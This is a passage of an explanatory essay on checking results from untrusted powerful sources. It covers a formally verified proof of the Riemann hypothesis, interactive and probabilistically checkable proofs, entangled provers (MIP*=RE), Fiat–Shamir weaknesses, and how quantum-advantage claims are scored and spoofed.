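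A much shorter proof soon made the question less important. Volunteers had deleted whatever the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8% of the original. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and packed the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

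On 26 November Rubinstein ran comparator in full on this version. The run took five hours and confirmed that the five theorems match the challenge. All six kernels, including two versions of Lean's own, accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computers could not run comparator in its usual isolation from the rest of the system, but Sutherland ran it that way and got the same result. So the Riemann hypothesis is proved, whatever the result of the two long runs on the original files.

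### The correspondence problem

All of these programs take the formal statement as given. The correspondence problem is whether that statement means the same as the theorem people have in mind. A person has to judge this, because the theorem's ordinary meaning is not written down in a form that a program could compare with the formal statement.

Buzzard's Xena post shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, meant to say that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the formal statement is false. Lean will compile the statement but won't accept any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem can then pass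 every check.

The Riemann hypothesis leaves little room for such a mistake. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement well over a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it. In Mathlib's version, which fits on one line, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one.

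The line is correct only if the definition of the zeta function behind it is correct. Experts in number theory had examined that definition, and Loeffler and Stoll had tested it by using it in the same project to prove Dirichlet's theorem, that a sequence such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... contains infinitely many primes. The proof depends on how the zeta function and related functions behave, so a badly wrong definition would probably have made it impossible.

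Other results and conjectures take far more work to state. In November 2026, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October, needs about 5,600 lines. Mathlib lacked most of the exceptional groups in the classification, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked their new definitions. He thought by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it.

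This is good evidence against accidental errors. The classification says that a list of groups is complete, so leaving out a group or defining one wrongly would normally make the statement false, and no proof would exist. The evidence is much weaker against someone deliberately choosing definitions that make the theorem easy. Its strength also depends on the theorem. For example, a mistake that weakened an inequality would make it easier to prove.

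Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but covers less than people assume. OpenAI's October results included 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

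Sometimes people disagree about what the original question was, and more machine checking can't settle that. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean and several independent checkers while mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the prize question.

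### A proof that nobody yet understands

Soon after the checks, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct", but noted that no human understood it yet. This bothered many mathematicians. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects some of their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. Brian Conrad thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

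The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written before the joint certification, objects that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. This is true of any long proof, and referees rarely check even ordinary papers that thoroughly. The association's other objection, that no human being could reasonably claim responsibility for the proof, is harder to answer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise expects authors to take responsibility for the correctness of their results, and counts understanding among the products of mathematics. Alpöge put his name to the proof, but he wrote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense" and that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

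De Toffoli holds that mathematical justification requires an argument that trained people can follow, and nobody had one for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Duede and Davey would say that people already knew the hypothesis was true in the fullest mathematical sense, because they understood the checkers. Neither view changes how confident anyone should be that the hypothesis is true. Understanding the proof is still valuable, because a mathematician who grasps the argument can see which other problems it might solve and might also find a simpler argument.

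That work began at once. The volunteers who mapped the original files found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of them. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established mathematics that Lean had lacked. Sernau's team also released a longer edition of the new proof, about 300,000 lines with explanatory notes, but at the time of its release no mathematician had read the whole proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the difficult bound on sums over primes to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, all of which it assumes for now without proving them.

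## Questioning a more powerful source that may lie

A proof checker needs a proof, but a source such as the Crystal Ball supplies only answers. Someone who can ask the source further questions may not need a proof. In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs, in which a prover makes a claim and a verifier with far less computing power questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but a lying prover will almost always fail to convince it of a false one, however powerful the prover is.

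### Two graphs that may be the same

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points, each with two links, but they are not isomorphic. In graphs with thousands of points, such differences can be very hard to find.

A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can supply the relabelling, which is easy to check. Nobody knows a general way to supply a short certificate that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗ = RE*, describe how a verifier can test this claim by asking questions:

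1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise the verifier repeats the test with a new coin toss and a new shuffle.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even the most powerful prover has to guess. A prover that falsely claims the graphs are different has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

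The soundness error is the greatest chance that a false claim passes, whatever the prover does. Here it is 1/2 for one round and 1/2^20 for twenty. This bound applies to the particular pair of graphs the verifier is asking about, whereas Friedman's randomised test of the Crystal Ball had no such bound for a single question. As with the Miller–Rabin test, the verifier's credence afterwards also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

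### Checking an enormous sum

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check the total of far more numbers than anyone could add up. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) describes the general method. As a small example, let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of g with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 9. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only remainders on division by 101 count.

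1. The prover sends the formula 5x + 2, claiming that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 10. The formula gives 52, so the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends 10y + 21, claiming that it equals g(10, y). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 21 and 31, add up to 52.
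4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives 91. The verifier works out g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 + 1 = 91 and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. The true formula, 5x + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 6x + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 8, which add up to 10. The true and false formulas are different straight lines, so they meet at most once, in this case at x = 0. When the verifier picks x = 10, the false formula gives 62 instead of 52, and the prover has to defend another false total. They might send 20y + 21, whose values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 41, which add up to 62. At y = 7 this gives 161, which is 60 modulo 101. The verifier finds that g(10, 7) is 91 and rejects the claim. This prover would have escaped only if the verifier had picked x = 0 or y = 0, which has a chance of just under 2%.

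In general, if g has m variables, none raised to a power above d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the soundness error is at most md/p. This is because two different polynomials of degree at most d in one variable agree at no more than d points, and in each of the m rounds the verifier might happen to pick one of those points. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 values to add up, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of g. If d is 1 and p is close to 2^128, a false total passes with probability below 10^(-36).

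The prover must send each formula before learning which number the verifier will pick. A prover who knew in advance that x would be 10 could send 90x + 61. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, as the false claim requires, and its value at x = 10 is 52, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the test and pass.

### What one prover can establish

Many questions that don't involve addition can be turned into sums. For 3-SAT, the problem about switch settings, there is a polynomial that equals 1 for a setting that meets every condition and 0 for any other setting. In it, multiplication stands for "and", and 1 − x stands for "not x". Adding up the polynomial's values over all settings gives the number of settings that work. To show that none works, the prover uses sum-check to show that this total is 0. The protocol uses remainders after division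 by a prime larger than the number of settings, so only a total of 0 can leave a remainder of 0.

The driver's question about routes translates into 3-SAT, so a powerful prover could convince the driver that no route under 100 km exists, even though nobody knows how to give a short certificate of this.

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every yes answer. Questioning one prover in this way cannot work for problems outside PSPACE, because a program with a polynomial amount of memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of passing.

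Finney argued that a sealed device that solves NP problems quickly would pass any test whose answers people can check quickly. That is true if the device supplies certificates, but people who can question it can also check its answers to PSPACE problems, and most computer scientists believe that many of these lie outside NP. For a similar reason, Leitsch and colleagues suggested testing an alleged hypercomputer with the question about two graphs. Passing this test would not show that the device can solve the halting problem, since an ordinary program can solve any PSPACE problem given enough time.

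Shamir's protocol can require far more work from the prover than the original calculation did. MIT's course notes describe a later protocol, which Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, that repeats sum-check once for each stage of a calculation. If the calculation has few stages, each with many steps running in parallel, the prover does only moderately more work than the calculation required, and the verifier does far less.

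### Reading a few bits of a proof

A verifier can also save work when there is a written proof. Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* describes the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). Someone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a verifier can check it by reading a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim has no proof, anything offered as one fails with at least a fixed probability, regardless of its length.

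A verifier who reads three bits of the proof catches a false claim almost half the time. One who repeats the test 50 times reads 150 bits and is fooled about once in 10^15 attempts. Random checks would work much less well on an ordinary proof, because a single bad step among millions of lines could ruin it and the reader would probably miss that step. The new format stores the proof as values of polynomials, and two different polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so an attempt to hide one bad step leaves contradictions throughout the text.

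Nobody needed this for the Riemann hypothesis, since a kernel could read the whole proof within minutes. It would matter for a proof so long that only the prover could store it. But the text must not change while the verifier reads it, and a prover who only answers questions about an imaginary text could alter it to suit each question. The definition in *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) treats the proof as a fixed function, which gives the same reply at a given position whatever else the verifier has asked.

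### Two provers who cannot confer

A second prover can prevent this, as when police question two suspects in separate rooms. Ji and colleagues give an example using graphs where every point has the same number of links. The provers claim they can divide the points into two groups so that at least 90% of the links run between the groups. The verifier knows that if no such division exists, then no division puts more than 60% of the links between the groups.

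The verifier picks a link at random and sends each prover one of its two ends, choosing separately for each. Each prover replies with the group its point belongs to. Their answers must match if they received the same point and differ if they received opposite ends. Honest provers who have agreed on a good division pass at least 95% of the time. If no good division exists, any pair passes at most 90% of the time, because provers who adjust their answers to suit the question risk contradicting each other. After enough rounds, the verifier can tell whether a good division exists without seeing it.

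Researchers think two provers can establish much more than one can. The class of problems two provers can handle, MIP, equals NEXP. A yes answer to a NEXP problem may need a certificate so long that reading it takes exponential time.

### Whether a program halts, however late

Chow had such methods in mind in 2004, when he accepted that testers could expose a Crystal Ball that was wrong about what happens within 10^100 steps. If the ball could change its answers, they might need a second one to question separately. But he did not think there could be a "PCP theorem for undecidable sets", which would let a prover supply a finite certificate that a program never halts.

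He was right about certificates. Suppose that every program that runs forever had a finite certificate that usually passed some random test, and that no supposed certificate for a halting program usually passed. Then one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible certificates and calculating each one's exact chance of passing. The same argument applies to questioning one prover, or two provers who share nothing but an agreed plan. A verifier with a time limit has only finitely many possible questions, so there are finitely many plans to try.

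Provers who share entangled particles have infinitely many strategies. Entanglement links quantum systems so that the results of separate measurements agree or disagree more often than any plan could arrange, although neither side can use it to send a message. Ji and colleagues describe a simple game that shows this effect. The verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each replies with a bit. If both received a 1, they win by giving different replies. Otherwise, they win by giving the same reply. Provers with only an agreed plan win at most 75% of the time, but entangled provers can win about 85% of the time.

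In January 2020 Ji and his co-authors proved that two entangled provers can convince a verifier that a program halts. Given any program M, the verifier can quickly construct a one-round test. If M halts, the provers have a strategy that always passes. If M runs forever, no strategy passes more than half the time, so repeating the test makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as the verifier likes. *Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020) explains that the verifier's work depends on the length of the program and not on how long it runs, so the verifier finishes quickly even if the number of steps M takes to halt is too large to write down.

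The proof works by shrinking tests:

1. In the simplest version of test n, the verifier runs M for n steps and accepts if it has stopped.
2. A compression procedure turns test 2^n into a much shorter test. The provers take over most of the verifier's work, including the choice of questions, and have to show that they did it properly. If they could always pass the long test, they can always pass the short one. If they could pass the long test at most half the time, the same is true of the short one.
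3. In the final version of test n, the verifier runs M for n steps and accepts if it stops. Otherwise the verifier uses the compressed form of test 2^n, which works the same way and so leads on to still larger tests.

If M halts, this chain eventually reaches a test that runs M long enough to see it halt, so honest provers can always pass, even at test 1. If M never halts, passing any test more than half the time requires at least as much entanglement as passing the next test that often. The required minimum keeps growing along the chain, so no finite amount of entanglement is enough.

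The result is written MIP∗ = RE. MIP∗ is the class of problems that entangled provers can handle, and RE is the class of problems whose yes answers a program can confirm by running until it stops. The equation also means that entangled provers can't handle any problem outside RE, because a program can search through ever larger quantum systems for a strategy that passes.

Aaronson's *MIP∗=RE* (2020) reports that when researchers first defined the class MIP∗, around 2003, nobody seriously considered that it might contain the halting problem. The result was surprising partly because extra connections between provers also help dishonest provers. If the provers could share every kind of correlation that doesn't let them communicate, even those that quantum theory forbids, the class would shrink to the problems that a program can solve in exponential time.

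The proof that MIP∗=RE is more than 200 pages long. In *MIP∗=RE and hypercomputation*, a February 2020 post to the mailing list where Friedman and Chow had argued, Taranovsky (2020) asked whether any subscriber had independently verified the proof. Ji and his colleagues have since used language models to write a complete Lean proof of the main statement.

### Whether a program never halts

The 2020 theorem does not show how to convince a verifier that a program runs forever. A reader of Aaronson's post hoped that entangled provers could convince him that ZFC is consistent, but then realised that they could not do so this way, because it would mean showing that a search for a contradiction never ends.

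Whether any provers could do it depends on the mathematical model of entanglement. In the tensor-product model, the provers have separate physical systems that share a joint state. In the commuting-operator model, both provers measure a single system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements doesn't matter. The models agree for finite systems, but the commuting-operator model allows more when systems can be infinite. Ji and colleagues showed this with a game that commuting-operator provers can always win but tensor-product provers win less than half the time.

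Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco = coRE* that commuting-operator provers can convince a verifier that a program never halts. The verifier can turn any program M into a test that these provers can always pass if M runs forever but will pass less than half the time if M halts. The class coRE consists of the problems for which a program can confirm any *no* answer by running until it stops.

Provers limited to the tensor-product model cannot reliably pass Lin's test for every program that runs forever. To see why, suppose they could:

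1. For every M that runs forever, some strategy on a finite quantum system would pass more than half the time. A program could find it by trying larger and larger systems and calculating how often each strategy passes.
2. The program would never find such a strategy for an M that halts. Lin's limit applies to all commuting-operator provers, and they can do anything that tensor-product provers can.
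3. Running this search alongside M would therefore show whether M halts, which no program can do for every M.

So for some programs that run forever, tensor-product provers pass Lin's test at most half the time, although commuting-operator provers can always pass. There must be infinitely many such programs, since otherwise one could solve the halting problem by giving the search a list of them. No other such test would let tensor-product provers reliably prove non-halting, because that would put non-halting in RE.

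If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine that looks for a contradiction in it is an example. Anyone could in principle calculate how often a finite strategy passes. If one passed more than half the time, that calculation and Lin's theorem would together prove from the usual axioms of set theory that the machine never halts, but Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof.

| Whom the verifier questions | What they can establish |
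|---|---|
| One prover | Yes answers to any problem in PSPACE |
| Two separated provers without entanglement | Yes answers to any problem in NEXP |
| Two separated provers with tensor-product entanglement | That a program halts, however late |
| Two separated provers with commuting-operator entanglement | That a program never halts |

### Questioning the sealed device

Taranovsky worked out how people might use the 2020 theorem about sealed devices. They would entangle two devices, by letting them touch or in some other way, then put them in separate rooms and question both. Each device is said to carry out a calculation of enormous but finite length, such as one with as many steps as a large Ackermann number. Yes and no answers about such a calculation are both in RE, so the devices could prove either. Taranovsky pointed out that without entanglement, an observer with N units of computing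 power cannot distinguish a hypercomputer from an ordinary computer with about 2^N bits of storage that someone has filled with impressive answers.

The same method would expose a wrong "halts", which testers cannot detect just by running the program. The devices' replies have a fixed length, so a faulty pair could not delay the verdict by printing digits forever, as Kosoy's non-standard device does. This result doesn't contradict Kosoy's theorem, because the theorem makes no assumptions about how a device works, while Taranovsky's test assumes that there are two devices that cannot communicate, that quantum mechanics is correct and that finite quantum systems can approximate the devices.

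This last assumption matters because the 2020 theorem's limit on lying provers applies only to tensor-product provers. If the devices could use commuting-operator entanglement that no finite system approximates, they might pass the test for a program that never halts. Lin's limit covers both kinds of provers, so a verifier using Lin's test does not need to know which model describes the devices. However, honest devices may be unable to pass Lin's test.

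They probably could not for some programs. In the discussion under Aaronson's post, Tobias Fritz explained that a property physicists expect of every sensible quantum field theory would limit devices in separate places to tensor-product correlations. If such devices passed Lin's test more than half the time, their strategy would amount to a finite certificate that the program never halts. Chow's doubt therefore still applies to devices that physics is likely to allow. If the Crystal Ball shows DOES NOT HALT for the Goldbach program, questioning a pair of balls could confirm the answer only if such a certificate exists, and nobody knows whether one does.

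Even proving that a program halts is far beyond any real device in the interesting cases. Aaronson wrote that it would take two astronomically powerful quantum computers sharing an astronomical amount of entanglement.

### What the guarantees assume

These tests work no matter how much computing power a liar has, but they depend on when the prover learns the verifier's random choices. In the test with two graphs, the coin toss has to stay secret, since a prover who saw it could always answer correctly. In sum-check, the prover can see each random number, but only after sending the formula that the number is used to test. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate, and questioning would add nothing.

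Two provers must not be able to communicate during the test. The verifier can put them far apart and demand replies before light could travel between them. This blocks messages but not entanglement, which the provers can set up beforehand. A verifier who assumed that no pair could win the game with two bits more than 75% of the time would draw the wrong conclusion about an entangled pair that won 85% of the time. Some older two-prover tests fail in this way against entangled liars. In 2012 Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed that two provers can still establish everything in NEXP even if they are entangled.

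The verifier's own program must also be correct. Researchers have used a proof assistant to check the argument that sum-check catches liars, but a programmer could still make a mistake when implementing the protocol. The correspondence problem also arises again, because a prover can honestly establish the total of a polynomial that doesn't express the question people care about.

### When a hash function replaces the coins

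Questioning convinces only the verifier who does it, because a stranger who reads the transcript cannot tell whether the random numbers were unpredictable or the two sides agreed on them beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to turn the conversation into a document that anyone can check. The prover calculates each number from the messages so far, instead of getting it from the verifier. The calculation uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a scrambled number of fixed length. Readers can repeat it to confirm that the prover did not choose the number freely. The method works for tests such as sum-check, in which the verifier's random numbers don't have to stay secret.

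A prover who fails a live test is caught, but one who uses a hash function can privately try different messages until one gives a number that lets a false total pass. In the example modulo 101, each attempt has about a 2% chance of passing, so the prover would need around fifty attempts on average. With a prime near 2^128, the prover would need far too many attempts for this to work, provided the hash function's outputs are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

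In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a liar can sometimes do much better than guessing. They studied a popular proof system based on the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. They could design a calculation, for any hash function the system uses, for which it accepts a proof of a false result. Researchers had known for years that the Fiat–Shamir method could fail, but their examples had been proof systems designed to fail.

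The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result was exciting in theory, but he did not expect it to lead to practical attacks because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. This is somewhat reassuring for calculations that people choose for their own purposes. It is less reassuring when the untrusted source also supplies the program, because the attack depends on the liar's freedom to design the calculation.

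## Quantum computers whose results are too costly to recompute

Since 2019 several groups have announced that their quantum computers performed a calculation that no ordinary, or "classical", computer could complete in a reasonable time. Researchers call this quantum advantage or quantum supremacy. It creates a real version of the problem with the Crystal Ball, because anyone who tries to check the output by redoing the calculation on a trusted classical computer runs into the same limit. Unlike hypercomputers, though, these machines do nothing that a classical computer couldn't do with enough time and memory.

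### Sampling from a random circuit

A quantum computer works on qubits. Describing the state of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. For 53 qubits that is about 9 × 10^15. Operations called gates act on one or two qubits at a time and change the amplitudes. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a single string, and the probability of each string is the square of the size of its amplitude.

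In random circuit sampling, experimenters choose a long sequence of gates at random and run this circuit many times. The quantum computer should output each string of bits with the probability that quantum mechanics predicts. Some strings are more likely than others because the paths through the circuit that lead to them reinforce one another, while the paths that lead to other strings cancel out. The strings have almost no practical use. Experimenters chose the task because it is much easier for a quantum computer than for a classical one.

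No single string is right or wrong, and a million runs on 53 qubits will hardly ever produce the same string twice, so nobody can estimate the probabilities by counting. Experimenters use the cross-entropy score instead:

1. Run the circuit many times and record the strings.
2. On a classical computer, calculate the ideal probability of each recorded string.
3. Average these probabilities, multiply by 2^n and subtract 1.

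Strings picked uniformly at random score about 0. A perfect quantum computer scores about 1 on a large random circuit, because it outputs likely strings more often and so its strings are, on average, twice as probable as ones picked at random.

Step 2 is the hard one, because the computation needed for even one ideal probability grows exponentially with circuit size. Hangleiter (2026) points out in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that scoring a noisy machine is even harder than imitating it, because an imitation can use shortcuts that make it as inaccurate as the machine, while the score requires the exact probabilities. For NP problems, by contrast, checking a proposed solution is easy.

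### Google's two claims

In 2019 Google ran random circuits on Sycamore, a processor with 53 working qubits. The largest circuit had 430 two-qubit gates and 1,113 single-qubit gates, according to *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020). Sycamore produced a million bit strings in about 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a state-of-the-art supercomputer would need about 10,000 years for the same task.

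Google made two claims, which need separate evidence. The first was that Sycamore had sampled from the right distribution, though with a lot of noise. The second was that no classical computer could do the same in a reasonable time.

The first claim depends on Sycamore's fidelity, which measures how close the state it produced was to the intended one. Google predicted a fidelity of 0.2% for the largest circuits, roughly that of a machine that worked perfectly in two runs out of a thousand and output random strings in the rest. The prediction comes from multiplying the chances that each part works. With error rates of about 0.6% per two-qubit gate and 4% per measurement, all 430 two-qubit gates and 53 measurements succeed about 0.9% of the time, and errors in the single-qubit gates reduce this further. If the prediction was right, the score should have been about 0.002.

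Google could not calculate the score for its hardest circuits. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) gives 43 qubits as the limit for exact simulation at the time, and reports an estimate that checking the hardest circuits would take millions of years. Google therefore scored circuits that were easier to simulate. Some used fewer qubits. Others used all 53 but left out the two-qubit gates along a line across the chip, which split it into two patches that a classical computer could simulate separately. A third kind left out only some of those gates. The scores agreed with the predictions, so Google inferred that the predictions also held for the full circuits. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) had already proposed extrapolating the score beyond the range that people could simulate.

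An early critique, *What Have Google's Random Quantum Circuit Simulation Experiments Demonstrated about Quantum Supremacy?* (2020), questioned whether the error model applied to circuits that nobody had simulated. Hangleiter answers that extrapolations from small circuits and from simplified ones gave the same result, which would be a strange coincidence if something went wrong only in the full circuits. People no longer have to rely on that argument for the 2019 experiment, because researchers have since used better simulation methods to calculate its score. The score agrees with Google's estimate within the margin of error.

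The second claim fared much worse. Soon after the announcement, other researchers estimated that a supercomputer could do the task in about two and a half days. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) estimated under 20 days, based on timing parts of the calculation on real machines. *Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits* (2021) described an actual run, which produced about a million independent strings in fifteen hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), with a score of 0.0037. The method in *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) produced three million strings in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 GPUs, about seven times as fast as Sycamore and with a higher score.

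Google's figure of 10,000 years was for one particular algorithm. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) note in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that it was never a lower bound on the time any algorithm would need. Nobody knows how to prove a useful lower bound of this kind, so the evidence that the task is hard is indirect, like the evidence that P and NP differ.

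Later machines have run much larger circuits. Google has used 70 qubits, a Chinese group has used 83, and the company Quantinuum has used 98 with far lower error rates. Hangleiter knows of no classical simulation that matches any of the random-circuit experiments except the one from 2019, and concludes that quantum advantage is real. Less than half of his colleagues agreed in an informal poll, and he thinks many had dismissed the whole idea when the first claim failed. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2025) estimates that a classical computer would need about 10^25 years to simulate a recent circuit run on Google's hardware. This is again the time needed by a known method. But classical simulation of the 2019 circuits has become about ten billion times faster than Google estimated, and another improvement of that size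 would still leave 10^15 years, so only a fundamentally better algorithm would threaten the claim.

### Scoring well without sampling

A machine can get a high cross-entropy score by outputting likely strings, even if it outputs them with the wrong frequencies. Suppose a circuit on two qubits gives the four possible strings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A perfect quantum computer scores 4 × (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) − 1 = 0.2. A program that always outputs the most likely string scores 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6.

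*Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (2021) describes a similar case with Google's circuits, in which 60 GPUs generated a million strings with a score of 0.739, hundreds of times Sycamore's. But some bits were the same in every string, so the program had not done the sampling task. Anyone could see this from the strings, but not from the score alone.

Other methods take advantage of the machine's noise. A classical program can calculate 2,000 perfect samples and mix them with 998,000 random strings, which gives an average score of 0.002. This is a fair method, because a machine with a fidelity of 0.2% does much the same thing. The lower the fidelity, the fewer perfect samples the program has to calculate, which makes the second claim easier to refute.

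The most worrying programs, which researchers call spoofers, run in polynomial time. They cut a circuit into small pieces by adding strong noise at carefully chosen places, then simulate the pieces separately. The resulting state has almost nothing in common with the intended one, yet the score can be of the same order as a real machine's. Hangleiter and others found that the score is a good guide to fidelity as long as the error rate per qubit in each layer of gates stays below a threshold, which shrinks as the number of qubits grows. Above the threshold, fidelity falls much faster than the score. Sycamore's error rate was at the threshold in 2019, and that of Google's later machine was well below it.

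On circuits like Google's, the best classical spoofing algorithms keep about 61–67% of their score with each extra layer of gates, while real quantum computers keep about 67–82%. The quantum computers therefore score higher on deep circuits, but nobody has proved that the spoofing algorithms can't improve.

Spoofing is a greater concern for people who could be deceived about how the machine works. Physicists who built the machine and tested its gates separately know that it is not running a spoofer, so they can learn a good deal about its fidelity from a high score. Hangleiter compares their evidence with the evidence for the Higgs boson, which also depended on models of the equipment. Someone who knows the machine only through its outputs can't be sure that it isn't running a spoofer.

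### Answers that verify themselves

Some quantum calculations have answers that anyone can check. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring. A classical computer can check its answer by multiplying the factors together, which takes a moment even for numbers with thousands of digits. The check does not depend on trusting the quantum computer or on any theory of its errors.

Correct factors establish only the first claim, that the answer is right. To conclude that a quantum computer found them, we would also have to establish that no classical computer could have, and mathematicians are less confident that factoring is hard for classical computers than that P and NP differ. In practice, quantum computers are also too small to factor the numbers that matter in cryptography. Hangleiter estimates that this would take a few thousand error-corrected qubits and billions of gates,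 far more than any machine of 2026 could manage.

Most quantum calculations don't have answers that are so easy to check. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed how a classical verifier can still test the result of any calculation that a quantum computer can do in polynomial time. Shamir's earlier interactive proofs also cover these calculations, but the honest prover may need far more power than a quantum computer has, while Mahadev's protocol needs only a quantum computer.

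A simpler test, which she and four colleagues published the same year, shows the main idea. It checks only whether the prover has a quantum computer:

1. The verifier chooses a function that gives the same output for exactly two inputs, whatever the output is. The prover receives the function, but only the verifier has a secret key that finds both inputs from an output.
2. The prover puts its qubits into a combination of all possible inputs, calculates the function, measures the output and sends it to the verifier. The qubits are now in a combination of the two inputs that give this output.
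3. The verifier picks one of two requests at random. The prover must either name one of the inputs, or name a set of positions at which the two inputs differ an even number of times.
4. The verifier checks the reply with the secret key.

A quantum computer can satisfy either request by choosing a suitable measurement, but the measurement destroys the combination, so it can't satisfy both. A classical program can always satisfy the first request by starting from an input it knows. It can guess the answer to the second with a 50% chance of being right, so it can pass 75% of the rounds. If a classical program could do much better, someone could copy it after step 2 and give each copy a different request. The two replies together would reveal information about both inputs that nobody without the key should be able to find.

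Mahadev's full protocol uses similar functions to make the prover commit to its qubits before learning what the verifier will check, much as in sum-check. The guarantee is weaker than in an interactive proof, holding only against provers that cannot break the encryption. The encryption relies on it being hard to recover a secret from a long list of slightly wrong equations. Experts believe this is hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 show that a standard hardness assumption can fail. Secure tests of this kind also need about as many qubits and gates as factoring does.

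### Certified random numbers

A less demanding approach uses circuits that a supercomputer can simulate, but only slowly. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* to obtain random numbers from a machine they did not have to trust. Their client sent random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum computer and asked for one string from each circuit. They accepted 30,010 strings, which took an average of 2.15 seconds each. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate each circuit.

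The client then picked 1,522 of the circuits at random and used four supercomputers to calculate the ideal probabilities of their strings. The score was 0.32, just above the researchers' pass mark of 0.3. By their model, a classical server four times as powerful as Frontier could have scored only about 0.09 in the time allowed. They concluded that at least 1,297 of the strings must have come from a quantum computer, and that the whole set held at least 71,313 bits of genuine randomness. The soundness error was one in a million.

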